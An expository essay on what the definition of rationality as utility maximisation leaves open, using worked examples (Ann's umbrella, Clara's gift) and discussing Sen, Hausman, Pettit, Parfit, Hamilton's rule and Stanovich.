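# Defining rationality as utility maximisation: whose utility, which function and which rule

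## The definition and what it leaves open

In economics, decision theory and much of philosophy, a rational agent is one that maximises utility. It chooses the available action with the highest utility or, if it cannot be sure of the results, the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how good or how preferred a result is. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea to seventeenth-century gambling problems, where Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at the average sum of money it would pay. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced the money with what it is worth to its owner. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. Jeremy Bentham and the later utilitarians used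 "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists now use it to mean a measure of what the agent prefers.

The definition is standard, but its users do not all mean the same thing by it. Blume and Easley (2007) remark in *Rationality* that no two economists define the term the same way, and Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, calls it one of the least well-defined central concepts in cognitive science. Much of the disagreement is about what the one-line definition leaves unspecified, and identifying those gaps requires a few preliminary concepts.

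### Acts, states, outcomes and preferences

Suppose Ann is going for a long walk and must decide whether to bring an umbrella. Decision theorists describe her problem in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts (or options) are what she can choose, in this case to take the umbrella or leave it. States are the features of the world that affect the result but that she does not control, in this case whether it rains. Outcomes are what results from an act in a given state. Ann could end up dry but carrying an umbrella, wet, or dry with her hands free.

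In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Savage (1972) treated an act as an assignment of one outcome to each state. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The act of breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. The cook could also break it into a saucer first, which leaves a saucer to wash, or throw it away. If the cook also does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two, because each state must specify both facts.

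The description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that few people have a settled preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because their preference depends on whether the drink comes with breakfast at 7 a.m. or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Leaving out such details makes a sensible person look inconsistent.

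A preference ranks one thing above another. An agent can also be indifferent between two things, and "weakly prefers" covers both cases. Theorists dispute whether a preference is a judgement in the agent's mind or only a pattern in what the agent chooses, but either reading will do for now.

### Numbers that rank and numbers that measure

The simplest utility function, an ordinal one, only records a ranking. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes someone listing the alternatives on lined paper, with preferred ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row. Any numbering of the rows will do as long as higher rows get higher numbers, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 carry the same information. Nobody seeks or accumulates utility in this sense, since it is only a position on a list.

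Ordinal utility is enough for an agent that knows what each act will lead to, but not for one that is uncertain, because averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one gamble has an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the agent's ranking of the outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

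A cardinal utility function also records the relative sizes of the gaps between options. The usual way to find them is to ask about lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; if they get 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. We can choose the zero point and the size of the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the person's preferences fix everything else.

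With cardinal utilities the average makes sense. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. The Stanford Encyclopedia's umbrella case puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and uses these utilities, which will be Ann's:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
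|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, carrying it: 5 | dry, carrying it: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so Ann should take it.

If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p). This equals 5, the utility of taking it, when p is one half, so Ann takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Multiplying all her utilities by ten, or adding seven to each, would not change her choices.

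### What the theorem proves

Why should anyone rank gambles by their average utility? The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from preferences among lotteries with stated probabilities and laid down four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
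- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which of them the agent prefers.

They proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) formalises the proof. The mathematics is not in doubt, but philosophers have challenged each condition as a requirement of rationality.

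Savage's version starts from preferences among ordinary acts, without stated probabilities. If these preferences meet his own, longer list of conditions, they determine a single probability function over states as well as a utility function. Savage infers beliefs from bets, so someone who would rather have a prize depend on rain than on a dry day counts as thinking rain is more likely.

Both theorems start from preferences and construct the numbers from them, so "maximise expected utility" has two readings, which Buchak separates. It can mean "given the utility function you have, maximise its expectation", or it can mean "have preferences such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Suppose Ann leaves the umbrella at home despite the 60% chance of rain. On the first reading, she has made a mistake if the numbers in the table really are her utilities. On the second,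 we can't tell from this one choice whether she has, because a different set of numbers might fit all her preferences, including this one. The theorems support only the requirement that some utility function fit her preferences. Showing that a single choice is a mistake requires a further account of what makes a utility function hers.

### Advising, predicting and interpreting

People use the definition for at least three purposes, one of which is advice. Savage said he wanted his conditions mainly to check that his own decisions were consistent, much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. If he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same kind of discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he soon changed one of the three preferences.

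The definition is also used to make predictions. An economist modelling a market assumes that traders roughly maximise expected utility and works out what prices follow. The assumption can be useful even if it is false of many individuals. Psychologists have found that people depart from it in systematic ways, and according to Buchak, theorists whose aim is purely descriptive have largely given it up for other models.

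The remaining job is interpretation, which means inferring people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe things by the bets they would accept, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis built the same idea into general accounts of how we understand one another. Chater notes a common view that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a person, an animal or a machine only if we expect it to act more or less rationally on them.

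In Buchak's own example, someone generally carries an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day leaves it behind although rain is almost certain. An interpreter concludes that this person finds carrying an umbrella a moderate burden compared with getting wet (about halfway on the scale used for Ann) and attributes the exception to carelessness. An adviser would say that the person chose badly that day. A forecaster wants to know whether it will happen again, and if it happens every Monday, the model should account for the day of the week.

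José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single way of filling out the theory serves all three of its purposes: guiding an agent's own choices, assessing whether an agent chose as it should, and explaining and predicting behaviour. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book of the same name, finds the argument mostly convincing. One of his examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to choose a programme that saves 200 for certain over one with a 1/3 chance of saving everybody. When the same two programmes are described as "400 lives are lost" and a 1/3 chance that no lives are lost, they tend to choose the gamble. To predict these choices, a theory has to treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different outcomes, but to criticise them, it has to treat the two as the same outcome.

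Bermúdez goes further and concludes that the theory cannot guide, assess, or explain and predict, because these tasks depend on one another. Buchak doubts this. She replies, rightly it seems, that a theorist can fairly assess how someone framed a problem even if the person could not have used the theory to frame it better. But the disease case does mean that a definition needs a stated purpose. Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, takes a similar view of the long quarrel between psychologists over whether people are rational. He attributes much of it to disciplines with different aims imposing one standard on each other.

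### The same umbrella with other verdicts

The calculation for Ann depended on several decisions made before any arithmetic. Changing them one at a time shows how much each affects the result.

What an agent should do depends on more than how the utility function ranks the outcomes. Ben faces the same 60% chance of rain as Ann and ranks the three outcomes as she does, but his utilities are 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to him and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this pair of functions to show that expected utility requires more than a ranking. The two functions reflect a real difference between Ben and Ann, since his break-even point is a 2/3 chance of rain and hers is 1/2. A definition that requires only "a function that ranks outcomes as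 the agent does" therefore doesn't determine what either of them should do.

The definition also leaves open whether utility measures what a person prefers or what is good for her. Ann's numbers measured what she prefers. Suppose she has a bad shoulder, which she ignores, and that a soaking would do her little harm. Numbers for how well her life goes might then be 3 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 10 for neither. Taking the umbrella scores 3 and leaving it scores 5.2, so leaving it is better for Ann even though she prefers to take it.

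Or suppose that the utility is her husband's. He has to go out later and will use the umbrella if it is there. If his utility is 0 when he is caught in the rain without it and 10 otherwise, his expected utility is 4 if she takes it and 10 if she leaves it. Preferences alone do not put the couple's utilities on a common scale, because the unit for each person is arbitrary. Adding their figures gives 9 for taking the umbrella and 14 for leaving it, but multiplying Ann's utilities by ten, which leaves her preferences unchanged, makes the totals 54 and 50. A definition that uses the utility of a family or a society therefore has to specify a common scale.

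The rule can change as well. Ben should leave the umbrella if he goes by the average, but take it if he compares only the worst outcome of each act, since 4 beats 2. Ann should take hers if she goes by the average, but leave it if she compares only the best outcomes, since 10 beats 5. Hardly anyone would defend the best-case rule, but caution about the worst case has serious defenders, and the word "maximise" does not exclude it.

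The definition also leaves open what kind of probability the 0.6 is. It could be Ann's own degree of belief, the confidence that her evidence warrants, or an objective chance. If she believes that the chance of rain is only 0.4 while the evidence supports 0.6, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 according to her beliefs and 4 according to the evidence, compared with 5 for taking it.

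A complete definition therefore has to settle at least these questions:

- Whose utility counts: what the agent prefers, what is good for the agent, or what is good for somebody else?
- What fixes the numbers, and what would show that someone had them wrong?
- Which consistency conditions must preferences meet?
- How do utility and probability combine? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four sources of trouble for expected utility here: unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.
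- What does "on the supposition that the agent does A" mean? Ann's umbrella neither causes rain nor is a sign of it, so evidential and causal decision theory agree about her. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not bring about.
- What should the agent expect of others who are maximising too?
- Does the rule apply to single acts, to whole plans or to standing dispositions? Savage counted the choice of a policy as one decision.
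- What can one ask of an agent that cannot work out the maximum? Savage admitted that planning even a picnic in full accordance with his principle is beyond human power.

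## Whose utility: what the chooser prefers or what is good for the chooser

An agent's own utility can mean her welfare, which is how well her life goes, or it can represent what she prefers. Maximising one can require a different act from maximising the other, as in the example of Ann's bad shoulder. The two are sure to agree only for someone who cares only about herself and is never wrong about what is good for her.

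The self-interest reading came first. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth took as the starting point of economics that people act only from self-interest. As Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977), Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general. He thought the typical man of his century was an impure egoist with some utilitarian leanings. He defended the principle only for war and trade, where he expected moral feeling to count for little. It also suited his question of how far purely selfish traders would serve the general good.

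William Stanley Jevons, a contemporary of Edgeworth, treated every pleasure and pain as an amount of one quantity, utility, and every desire as a desire for more of it. This psychology makes preferences complete and transitive, because amounts of a single quantity can always be put in order. According to Sugden's *Rational Choice* (1991), economists grew embarrassed by it from the 1930s and tried to rebuild utility theory without it.

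They eventually adopted the preference reading, on which a utility function represents a ranking that may come from self-interest, love, duty or spite. On the self-interest reading, kindness is rational only if the kind person benefits overall, through returned favours or pleasure, and anyone who knowingly makes her own life worse is irrational. On the preference reading, a person can ruin herself to feed strangers and be fully rational, since none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions concerns her welfare. She would be irrational if she preferred giving the strangers dinner to eating it herself and then ate it anyway, or if her preferences ran in a circle.

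### Giving away 100 dollars

Clara has 100 dollars to spare. She can spend it on an evening out or send it to a fund for a family whose house has flooded. If she sends it, there is a 60% chance that it will reach the family, and she will hear whether it did.

| | Evening out | Gift arrives | Gift goes astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's welfare | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Clara's preferences | 4 | 10 | 0 |

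The welfare figures measure how much each outcome benefits Clara. An evening out would do her a lot of good, and the news that the family is back at home would do her slightly more. The preference figures come from the lottery method used earlier for holidays. She is indifferent between the evening out and a 40% chance that the gift arrives.

Giving has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 in either row. Clara should therefore keep the money on the self-interest reading, where keeping it has a utility of 8, and give it away on the preference reading, where keeping it has a utility of 4. The three outcomes are in the same order in both rows, so her ranking alone would not reveal which reading someone had used. But she should give only if the chance of success is above 80% on the self-interest reading, compared with 40% on the preference reading.

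Now suppose she will never find out what happened to the money. The gift then adds much less to her welfare, perhaps 2 for the pleasure of having tried. But if she cares about helping the family and not about hearing that it was helped, her preference figures don't change and she still gives.

### Egoism by definition

A defender of self-interest might reply that the welfare row must be wrong, because Clara would not have given the money away unless giving was better for her.

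Sen argues against this reply in *Rational Fools*. If someone chooses x when y was available, the theorist declares that she has "revealed" a preference for x, then defines her personal utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. Under these definitions she can hardly avoid maximising her own utility, unless she is inconsistent. A single-minded egoist, an extreme altruist and a class-conscious militant all count as pursuing their own interests. Sen calls this definitional egoism, and notes that Joseph Butler was already arguing against it in sermons of the 1720s. Butler's point was that all my desires are mine, including my love of my neighbour, but I am not the object of all of them.

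The definitions are harmless if "utility" only ever means a number that represents a ranking. The trouble comes from calling that number the person's interest or welfare, which turns a claim about notation into a claim about human motives. Sen objects that the method presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because there are other sources of evidence about welfare: one could ask Clara how her week went. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which her own welfare is only one. (Whether consistency by itself rules out any behaviour is a separate question, and Sen grants that it rules out some.)

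Some philosophers deliberately tie welfare to preference by holding that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980 that if every want counts, self-sacrifice becomes impossible. Clara wanted most of all to help the family, so on this view a gift that reaches them cannot have left her worse off on balance, however much she gave up. The usual fix is to count only her wants about her own life, which separates her welfare from her preferences again.

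### Sympathy and commitment

Peter and Schmid (2005) take Sen's critique to depend on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives (*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. In Sen's example, a person who feels sick because she knows that others are being tortured is showing sympathy. If the knowledge does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her motive is commitment.

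Sen calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathetic person is herself pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain. But Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that expecting to feel better is not the same as acting in order to feel better. Clara might be delighted by the news from the family even though delight was never her aim. Peacock concludes that commitment depends on the reason for the act, not on the welfare the agent expects from it, so a committed act may also happen to be the best one for the agent.

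Sen later split the assumption of self-interest into three parts, which Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, lays out as answers to separate questions. Applied to Clara, they look like this:

| Assumption | What it asserts | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Her welfare depends only on her own consumption and the rest of her own life | Good news about the family makes her better off |
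| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | She aims at the family's recovery, at a cost to herself |
| Self-goal choice | She chooses only in pursuit of her own goals | She gives because a neighbour asked her to, without sharing the neighbour's aim |

To account for sympathy, the standard model has to drop only the assumption of self-centred welfare. The economist Gary Becker did this when he put altruism into the utility function and kept the rest of the model. Accounting for commitment requires larger changes. Sen's examples of commitment, listed in Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation*, include voting, telling the truth, contributing to public goods and working hard when slacking would go unpunished. Committed acts need not be noble, and Sen adds near the end of *Rational Fools* that many serve a class or a community rather than oneself alone or everybody.

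One can still try to explain all of these by self-interest. Perhaps people keep promises because they benefit from a reputation for reliability. Cudd answers that this conflicts with how it feels to keep a promise, and that once economists allow mental states into their explanations, they have no theoretical reason to insist on selfish ones. How it feels is weak evidence, since people flatter themselves. A better test is a promise that nobody else knows about, or a gift whose fate the giver will never learn. Someone who still keeps the promise or makes the gift isn't doing it for reputation or to hear what became of the gift. She might be avoiding guilt, which a satisfaction term in the utility function could represent. Osmani replies on Sen's behalf that people often keep commitments because they think they ought to, beyond any satisfaction they get. That seems right, if only because guilt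 is hard to explain in someone who did not already think the act wrong.

### Does commitment fall outside preference?

So commitment is a problem for the self-interest reading. Sen thought it was also a problem for the preference reading. He returned to this in 2005 in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, where he argued that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish.

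The philosopher Philip Pettit doubts that this is possible. As Cudd explains, he distinguishes commitments that modify a person's goals from commitments that displace them. If a friend's appeal leads Clara to want the family back in their house, her goals have changed, and she acts on the new ones. Pettit accepts this, and a decision theorist can too. If the commitment instead displaced her goals, she would act on the friend's goal without making it her own. Pettit finds this hard to understand, because acting intentionally means trying to bring about something one aims at. If nothing Clara aims at explains the gift, it is unclear in what sense it was her act.

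In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen imagines that you have the window seat on a plane and your neighbour asks you to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game better. You like the sun and think the game is a waste of his time, but you pull the shade down anyway. You are not doing it for your own comfort, or for his welfare, since you think he would be better off reading. Sen concludes that you have let his goal govern your act. Pettit can answer that you did have a goal of your own, which was to be considerate to a stranger or to respect a reasonable request. This answer is plausible, but it is hard to construct a case where no such answer is available, which should make one a little suspicious. If any act shows a goal that the agent had, then "people act on their own goals" is true by definition, as definitional egoism was.

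Cudd tries to defend goal-displacing commitment by proposing that some commitments are tacit and regulate behaviour without becoming conscious. For example, most people tell the truth when asked the time, without having truthfulness as an aim. This describes much ordinary conduct well, but it is less clear that it helps Sen. An economist who treats preference as a pattern of choice does not require a conscious aim, and can fit a utility function to a habitual truth-teller as easily as to anyone else. The *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* contains a different defence, that some goals are shared and do not reduce to individual goals. That defence belongs with the theory of teams.

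Daniel Hausman, also replying to Sen in 2005, started from the word "preference". The short essay *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes committed action as choosing an outcome that we do not subjectively prefer. In Hausman's view, descriptions like this use "prefer" to mean something like liking, or expecting to benefit. If a preference is instead a ranking based on everything the agent thinks relevant to the choice, it already takes duties and promises into account. Clara's commitment is then one of the reasons why she prefers to give, and choosing against one's preferences is a mistake or a weakness of will.

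Hausman's proposal works well for Clara. Her commitment lowered the utility of the evening out from 8 to 4, and the calculation still worked. The proposal also works for Sen's plane example, provided that an outcome can include how it came about, such as "shade up, after refusing him". Sen himself recommends describing outcomes this way, and calls an outcome so described a comprehensive outcome.

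A utility function works less well for a commitment that acts as a limit on what one will do. Suppose Clara has promised the money to the fund and would not accept any risk of breaking the promise, however small, for any sum. Her first choice is to keep the promise and be a million dollars richer, her second is just to keep it, and her last is to break it. But she would rather have her second choice for certain than any lottery between the first and the last that carries some chance of the last. This violates continuity, so although her ranking is clear, no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents it. Few people are that rigid, since anyone who drives to a meeting she has promised to attend accepts some risk of not arriving.

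On balance, Pettit and Hausman are more convincing than Sen on whether commitment is compatible with maximising, but much of Sen's case still stands. A theorist who accepts Hausman's broad notion of preference can no longer infer that people benefit from what they choose. A single ranking also hides the reasons behind it, which matter for prediction. For example, Clara will give less when the fund stops sending news if she gave from sympathy, but probably not if she gave from commitment.

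### Preferences that may need correcting

Defining utility by preference leaves open whether to use the preferences people have or improved versions of them. The case for improving preferences is strongest when they come from false beliefs, habits of resignation or addiction, but each of these sources raises different difficulties.

False beliefs are the easiest to deal with. Suppose the fund is badly run and only 5% of gifts arrive. Clara believes the figure is 60%, so she prefers giving. With the true figure, giving is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to her, far below the 4 for an evening out. She derived her preference for giving from a sound preference about outcomes and a false belief, and only the belief needs correcting. Sugden reports that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume took this view, holding that a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement or leads someone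 to choose inadequate means, and that even then the fault lies in the judgement. A definition that distinguishes acts from outcomes can therefore correct for misinformation by changing the probabilities, without changing the utility function.

Adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available, are harder because the person may have all her facts right. Jon Elster's model for them was the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a girl values college at 8 and a job in the family shop at 5. Her parents tell her that college is out of the question, and over the years the value she puts on it drops to 2. When a college finally offers her a place, she turns it down, which is the right choice by her present preferences. On Elster's account, the problem is that her preference changed because the option disappeared, rather than because she learned anything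 about college. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, which he thought compatible with autonomy. The distinction is useful but hard for an observer to apply, and if a person loses her sight and comes to care less about painting, her new preference does not seem to need correcting.

Derek Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful if you don't get one within the hour, but you have a lifetime's supply, so you always satisfy it at once. If we judge how well your life goes by adding up your satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the drug greatly improves it, which almost nobody believes. Parfit suggested looking instead at preferences about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer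 a life without the drug. Sen's idea of a meta-ranking, a ranking of the preference rankings one might have, can be used in a similar way. Osmani describes it as asking whether one really likes the preferences one happens to have. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and still rank the abstainer's preferences above her own. But someone's preferences about her preferences can also come from a harsh upbringing or a passing fashion, so they don't have authority just because they are higher-order.

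The most general proposal is to use what the agent would want if she were fully informed. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Peter Railton's version asks what the informed self would want the actual, uninformed self to pursue. In his example, a traveller feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton's wording matters because the actual traveller may need things, such as a guidebook, that a fully informed self would have no use for.

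However, information does not always improve desires. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone vividly aware of what goes on inside other people's bodies might never want to eat in company again, but this would not show that their earlier dinners with others had been a mistake. David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether there is a single informed point of view to consult. Comparing life in a monastery with life at sea would require knowing both from within, and having lived one may change how the other feels.

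Full information is a plausible standard for what is good for a person or what she has most reason to do, but as a standard for rational choice it would count people as irrational for not knowing what they could not have known. Someone who gives to a fund on excellent evidence that turns out to be forged has chosen rationally, even though her fully informed self would have wanted her to keep the money. Full information also does not ensure that preferences match welfare, because a fully informed Clara may be even more willing than the actual Clara to sacrifice herself for the family. Railton's account avoids this problem only by appealing to what the informed self would want for the actual self's own sake, which already relies on a notion of welfare.

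### Sliding from one reading to the other

Most writers who go wrong here use one reading of utility to defend the definition and the other to draw conclusions from it.

People often infer benefit from preference. They might argue that Clara is rational and so maximises her utility, that she gave the money away, and that giving therefore made her better off. The premises are true if utility represents her preferences, but the conclusion is about her welfare, and on the figures above her expected welfare fell from 8 to 6. The same inference appears in arguments about markets. Edgeworth showed that, under his assumptions, a competitive equilibrium leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. This is a result about welfare if the traders are self-interested and well informed. But if utility represents only their preferences, it means that no one can get something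 they rank higher without someone else getting something they rank lower, which may be of little benefit to traders who are misinformed or addicted. The standard proof also assumes that each trader cares only about his own goods, so it can fail if traders feel even ordinary sympathy for one another.

Writers just as often start by defining rationality as consistency and end up treating it as selfishness. An author may define a rational agent as one with complete and transitive preferences, which sounds undemanding, and a few pages later conclude that rational agents do not vote, give anonymously or keep unenforceable promises. These conclusions require a further premise about what the agents want.

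The simplest way to check whether an argument shifts between the two meanings of "utility" is to replace the word throughout, first with "what she prefers" and then with "what is good for her". A sound argument holds under one of the replacements, while an argument that shifts has a false or unsupported step under each. Another check is whether the definition allows a person to knowingly and rationally make herself worse off. If it does, "utility" means preference, and the author needs further evidence before using words like "gains" or "better off". Hausman and Michael McPherson, writing on welfare economics in 2009, said that preferences are a guide to people's welfare to the extent that people are self-interested and judge well what will benefit them, so the evidence would have to bear on both conditions.

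## Whose utility: genes, families, designers and later selves

Clara's two rows of figures both gave her own utility on the day she decided what to do with her 100 dollars. Biologists, economists who study the family and engineers use the same formula with the utility of something or somebody else. Arguably, Clara should also take into account the utility of the person she will be in twenty years.

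### Three standards for one animal

In 2006 the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three things researchers mean when they call an animal rational. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that the animal reasons, so that its beliefs and desires explain and support what it does. Economists mean that its choices are consistent enough to count as maximising some function, whatever the function is and whatever goes on in the animal's head. Biologists mean that it maximises inclusive fitness, roughly its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, labels the three P-rationality, E-rationality and B-rationality.

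Kacelnik defines B-rationality, the biologist's standard, as consistent maximisation of fitness. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) point out in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* that a B-rational animal is therefore also E-rational, or rational by the economist's standard. An E-rational animal need not be B-rational, however. A warbler may consistently feed whichever chick begs loudest, even when that chick is an unrelated cuckoo. If cuckoos are common enough, this habit is E-rational but not B-rational.

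Berg and Gigerenzer think the opposite combination occurs too. Some animals occasionally try a poorer source of food and so notice if it has improved. Suppose a bird has ten days left in a season. Its usual patch yields 10 berries a day. Another patch yielded 6 when the bird last looked, and there is a 10% chance that it now yields 16. A bird that never checks gets 100 berries. A bird that checks on the first day gets 6 + 90 = 96 if nothing has changed and 160 if the patch has improved, so it averages 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 160 = 102.4. Checking is therefore better on average, but if the patch has not improved, an observer who records only the daily yield sees the bird choose 10 berries over 6 on nine days and 6 over 10 on one.

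From cases like this, Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that an animal can do well without obeying the economist's consistency conditions. That is true if the conditions apply only to the day's berries. If the outcome also includes what the bird learns, "6 berries and news of the other patch" differs from "6 berries", and the inconsistency disappears. Berg and Gigerenzer object that relabelling can make almost any behaviour consistent, since an apple on Monday need not be the same option as an apple on Tuesday. Biologists can partly avoid this problem because they count news as part of the bird's outcome only if it can affect fitness. The bird doesn't need to work any of this out. A fixed habit of checking the other patch now and then is enough, so the bird can be B-rational without being P-rational.

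The three standards are easy to confuse when people and animals take the same test. Zilhão describes an experiment in which Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had chimpanzees play the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and neither gets anything if the other refuses it. The chimpanzees almost always made selfish offers and accepted almost anything above zero, whereas people often refuse low offers as unfair. The chimpanzees come closer to maximising food than people do to maximising money. But someone who refuses 1 dollar out of 10 may prefer nothing to an unfair dollar, and her refusal is irrational only if the experimenter has already decided that her utility is money.

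### A mother feeding her child

Kacelnik's lactation case shows how the biological standard can favour an act that costs the individual something. Suppose that a feed costs the mother 2 units and gives the child 5, where the units measure expected reproduction. Counting only herself, the mother loses by it. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours a costly act towards a relative when

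r × b > c

where c is the cost to the one who acts, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. For a mother and child r is one half. The feed is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2, so she should feed. Later, when the child can eat other food, the same feed gives it only 3. That is worth 1.5 to her, so she should stop. The switch comes when the benefit falls to 4.

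For the child, by contrast, its own benefit counts in full and its mother's loss counts half, so every feed that brings it more than 1 unit raises its inclusive fitness. At a benefit of 3, one more feed lowers the mother's inclusive fitness by 0.5 and raises the child's by 2. Robert Trivers used reasoning of this kind in the 1970s to explain why mothers and young come into conflict over weaning. We therefore need to specify whose inclusive fitness is to be maximised.

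Economists have a formula that looks much like Hamilton's. Becker and Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, assume that altruistic parents maximise a dynastic utility function. For a parent with one child, a simple version is

U(parent) = v(parent's consumption) + a × U(child)

where v is what the parent gets from her own consumption and a is her degree of altruism. The child's utility includes the grandchild's in the same way, and so on down the line. Parents in the full model also choose how many children to have. One of its predictions is that, in an economy open to world markets, more altruistic parents have more children.

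Hamilton's weight comes from the family tree, but an economist has to infer a from what the parent does. Suppose the cost of 2 and the benefits of 5 and 3 are now utilities. A mother who feeds when the benefit is 5 and stops when it is 3 has an a between 2/5 and 2/3. A second mother who still feeds at 3 has an a of at least 2/3. She is making a mistake by Hamilton's rule, but on the dynastic account she just cares more about her child. An adoptive mother with no blood tie has an r of zero and may have an a as high as anyone's. The two weights also shrink at different rates over generations. If a is 0.7 in each generation, a grandchild counts for 0.49 in the grandmother's utility, compared with a relatedness of 0.25.

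Despite its name, dynastic utility represents one parent's preferences, including how much she is willing to give up for her descendants. Her husband may have a different value of a. Whether a choice that maximises her dynastic utility is best for the family depends on how much weight each member ought to get, and her choices cannot determine that.

### Where people and their genes part

Genes have no preferences, so "the genes' goals" can only be shorthand for the effects that made some genes more common than others. The shorthand is useful because those effects can conflict with a person's own goals. In Discover, Steven Pinker gives the examples of contraception, adopting unrelated children and vows of celibacy. A couple who use contraception for twenty years may be consistent, well informed and happy with the result, and still pass on none of their genes.

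The psychologist Keith Stanovich built a theory of rationality on this gap. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, he borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of genes as replicators and bodies as the vehicles that carry them. He argues that people are vehicles that can set their own goals and pursue them against the replicators' interests. In *Individual differences in reasoning*, Stanovich and West (2000) write that evolution optimises at the level of the genes, while instrumental rationality means maximising utility for the whole person. They stress that the two goals nearly always coincide; being able to walk round furniture, for example, serves both.

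One of their examples of disagreement is probability matching. Suppose a light comes on at the left in 70% of trials and at the right in the rest, and you win a prize for each correct guess. Always guessing left is right 70% of the time. Rats and people tend to guess left on about 70% of trials, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Stanovich and West report an argument by Gerd Gigerenzer that matching could still be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative could spread once everyone did it. Competition for food is one way this might happen. Suppose one bush has 7 berries and another has 3. If ten birds all go to the first bush, they get 0.7 berries each, and a bird that switched to the second would get all 3. If seven go to the first and three to the second, each gets 1 and none would gain by moving. Someone guessing lights for money has no rivals,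 so matching only reduces her expected winnings.

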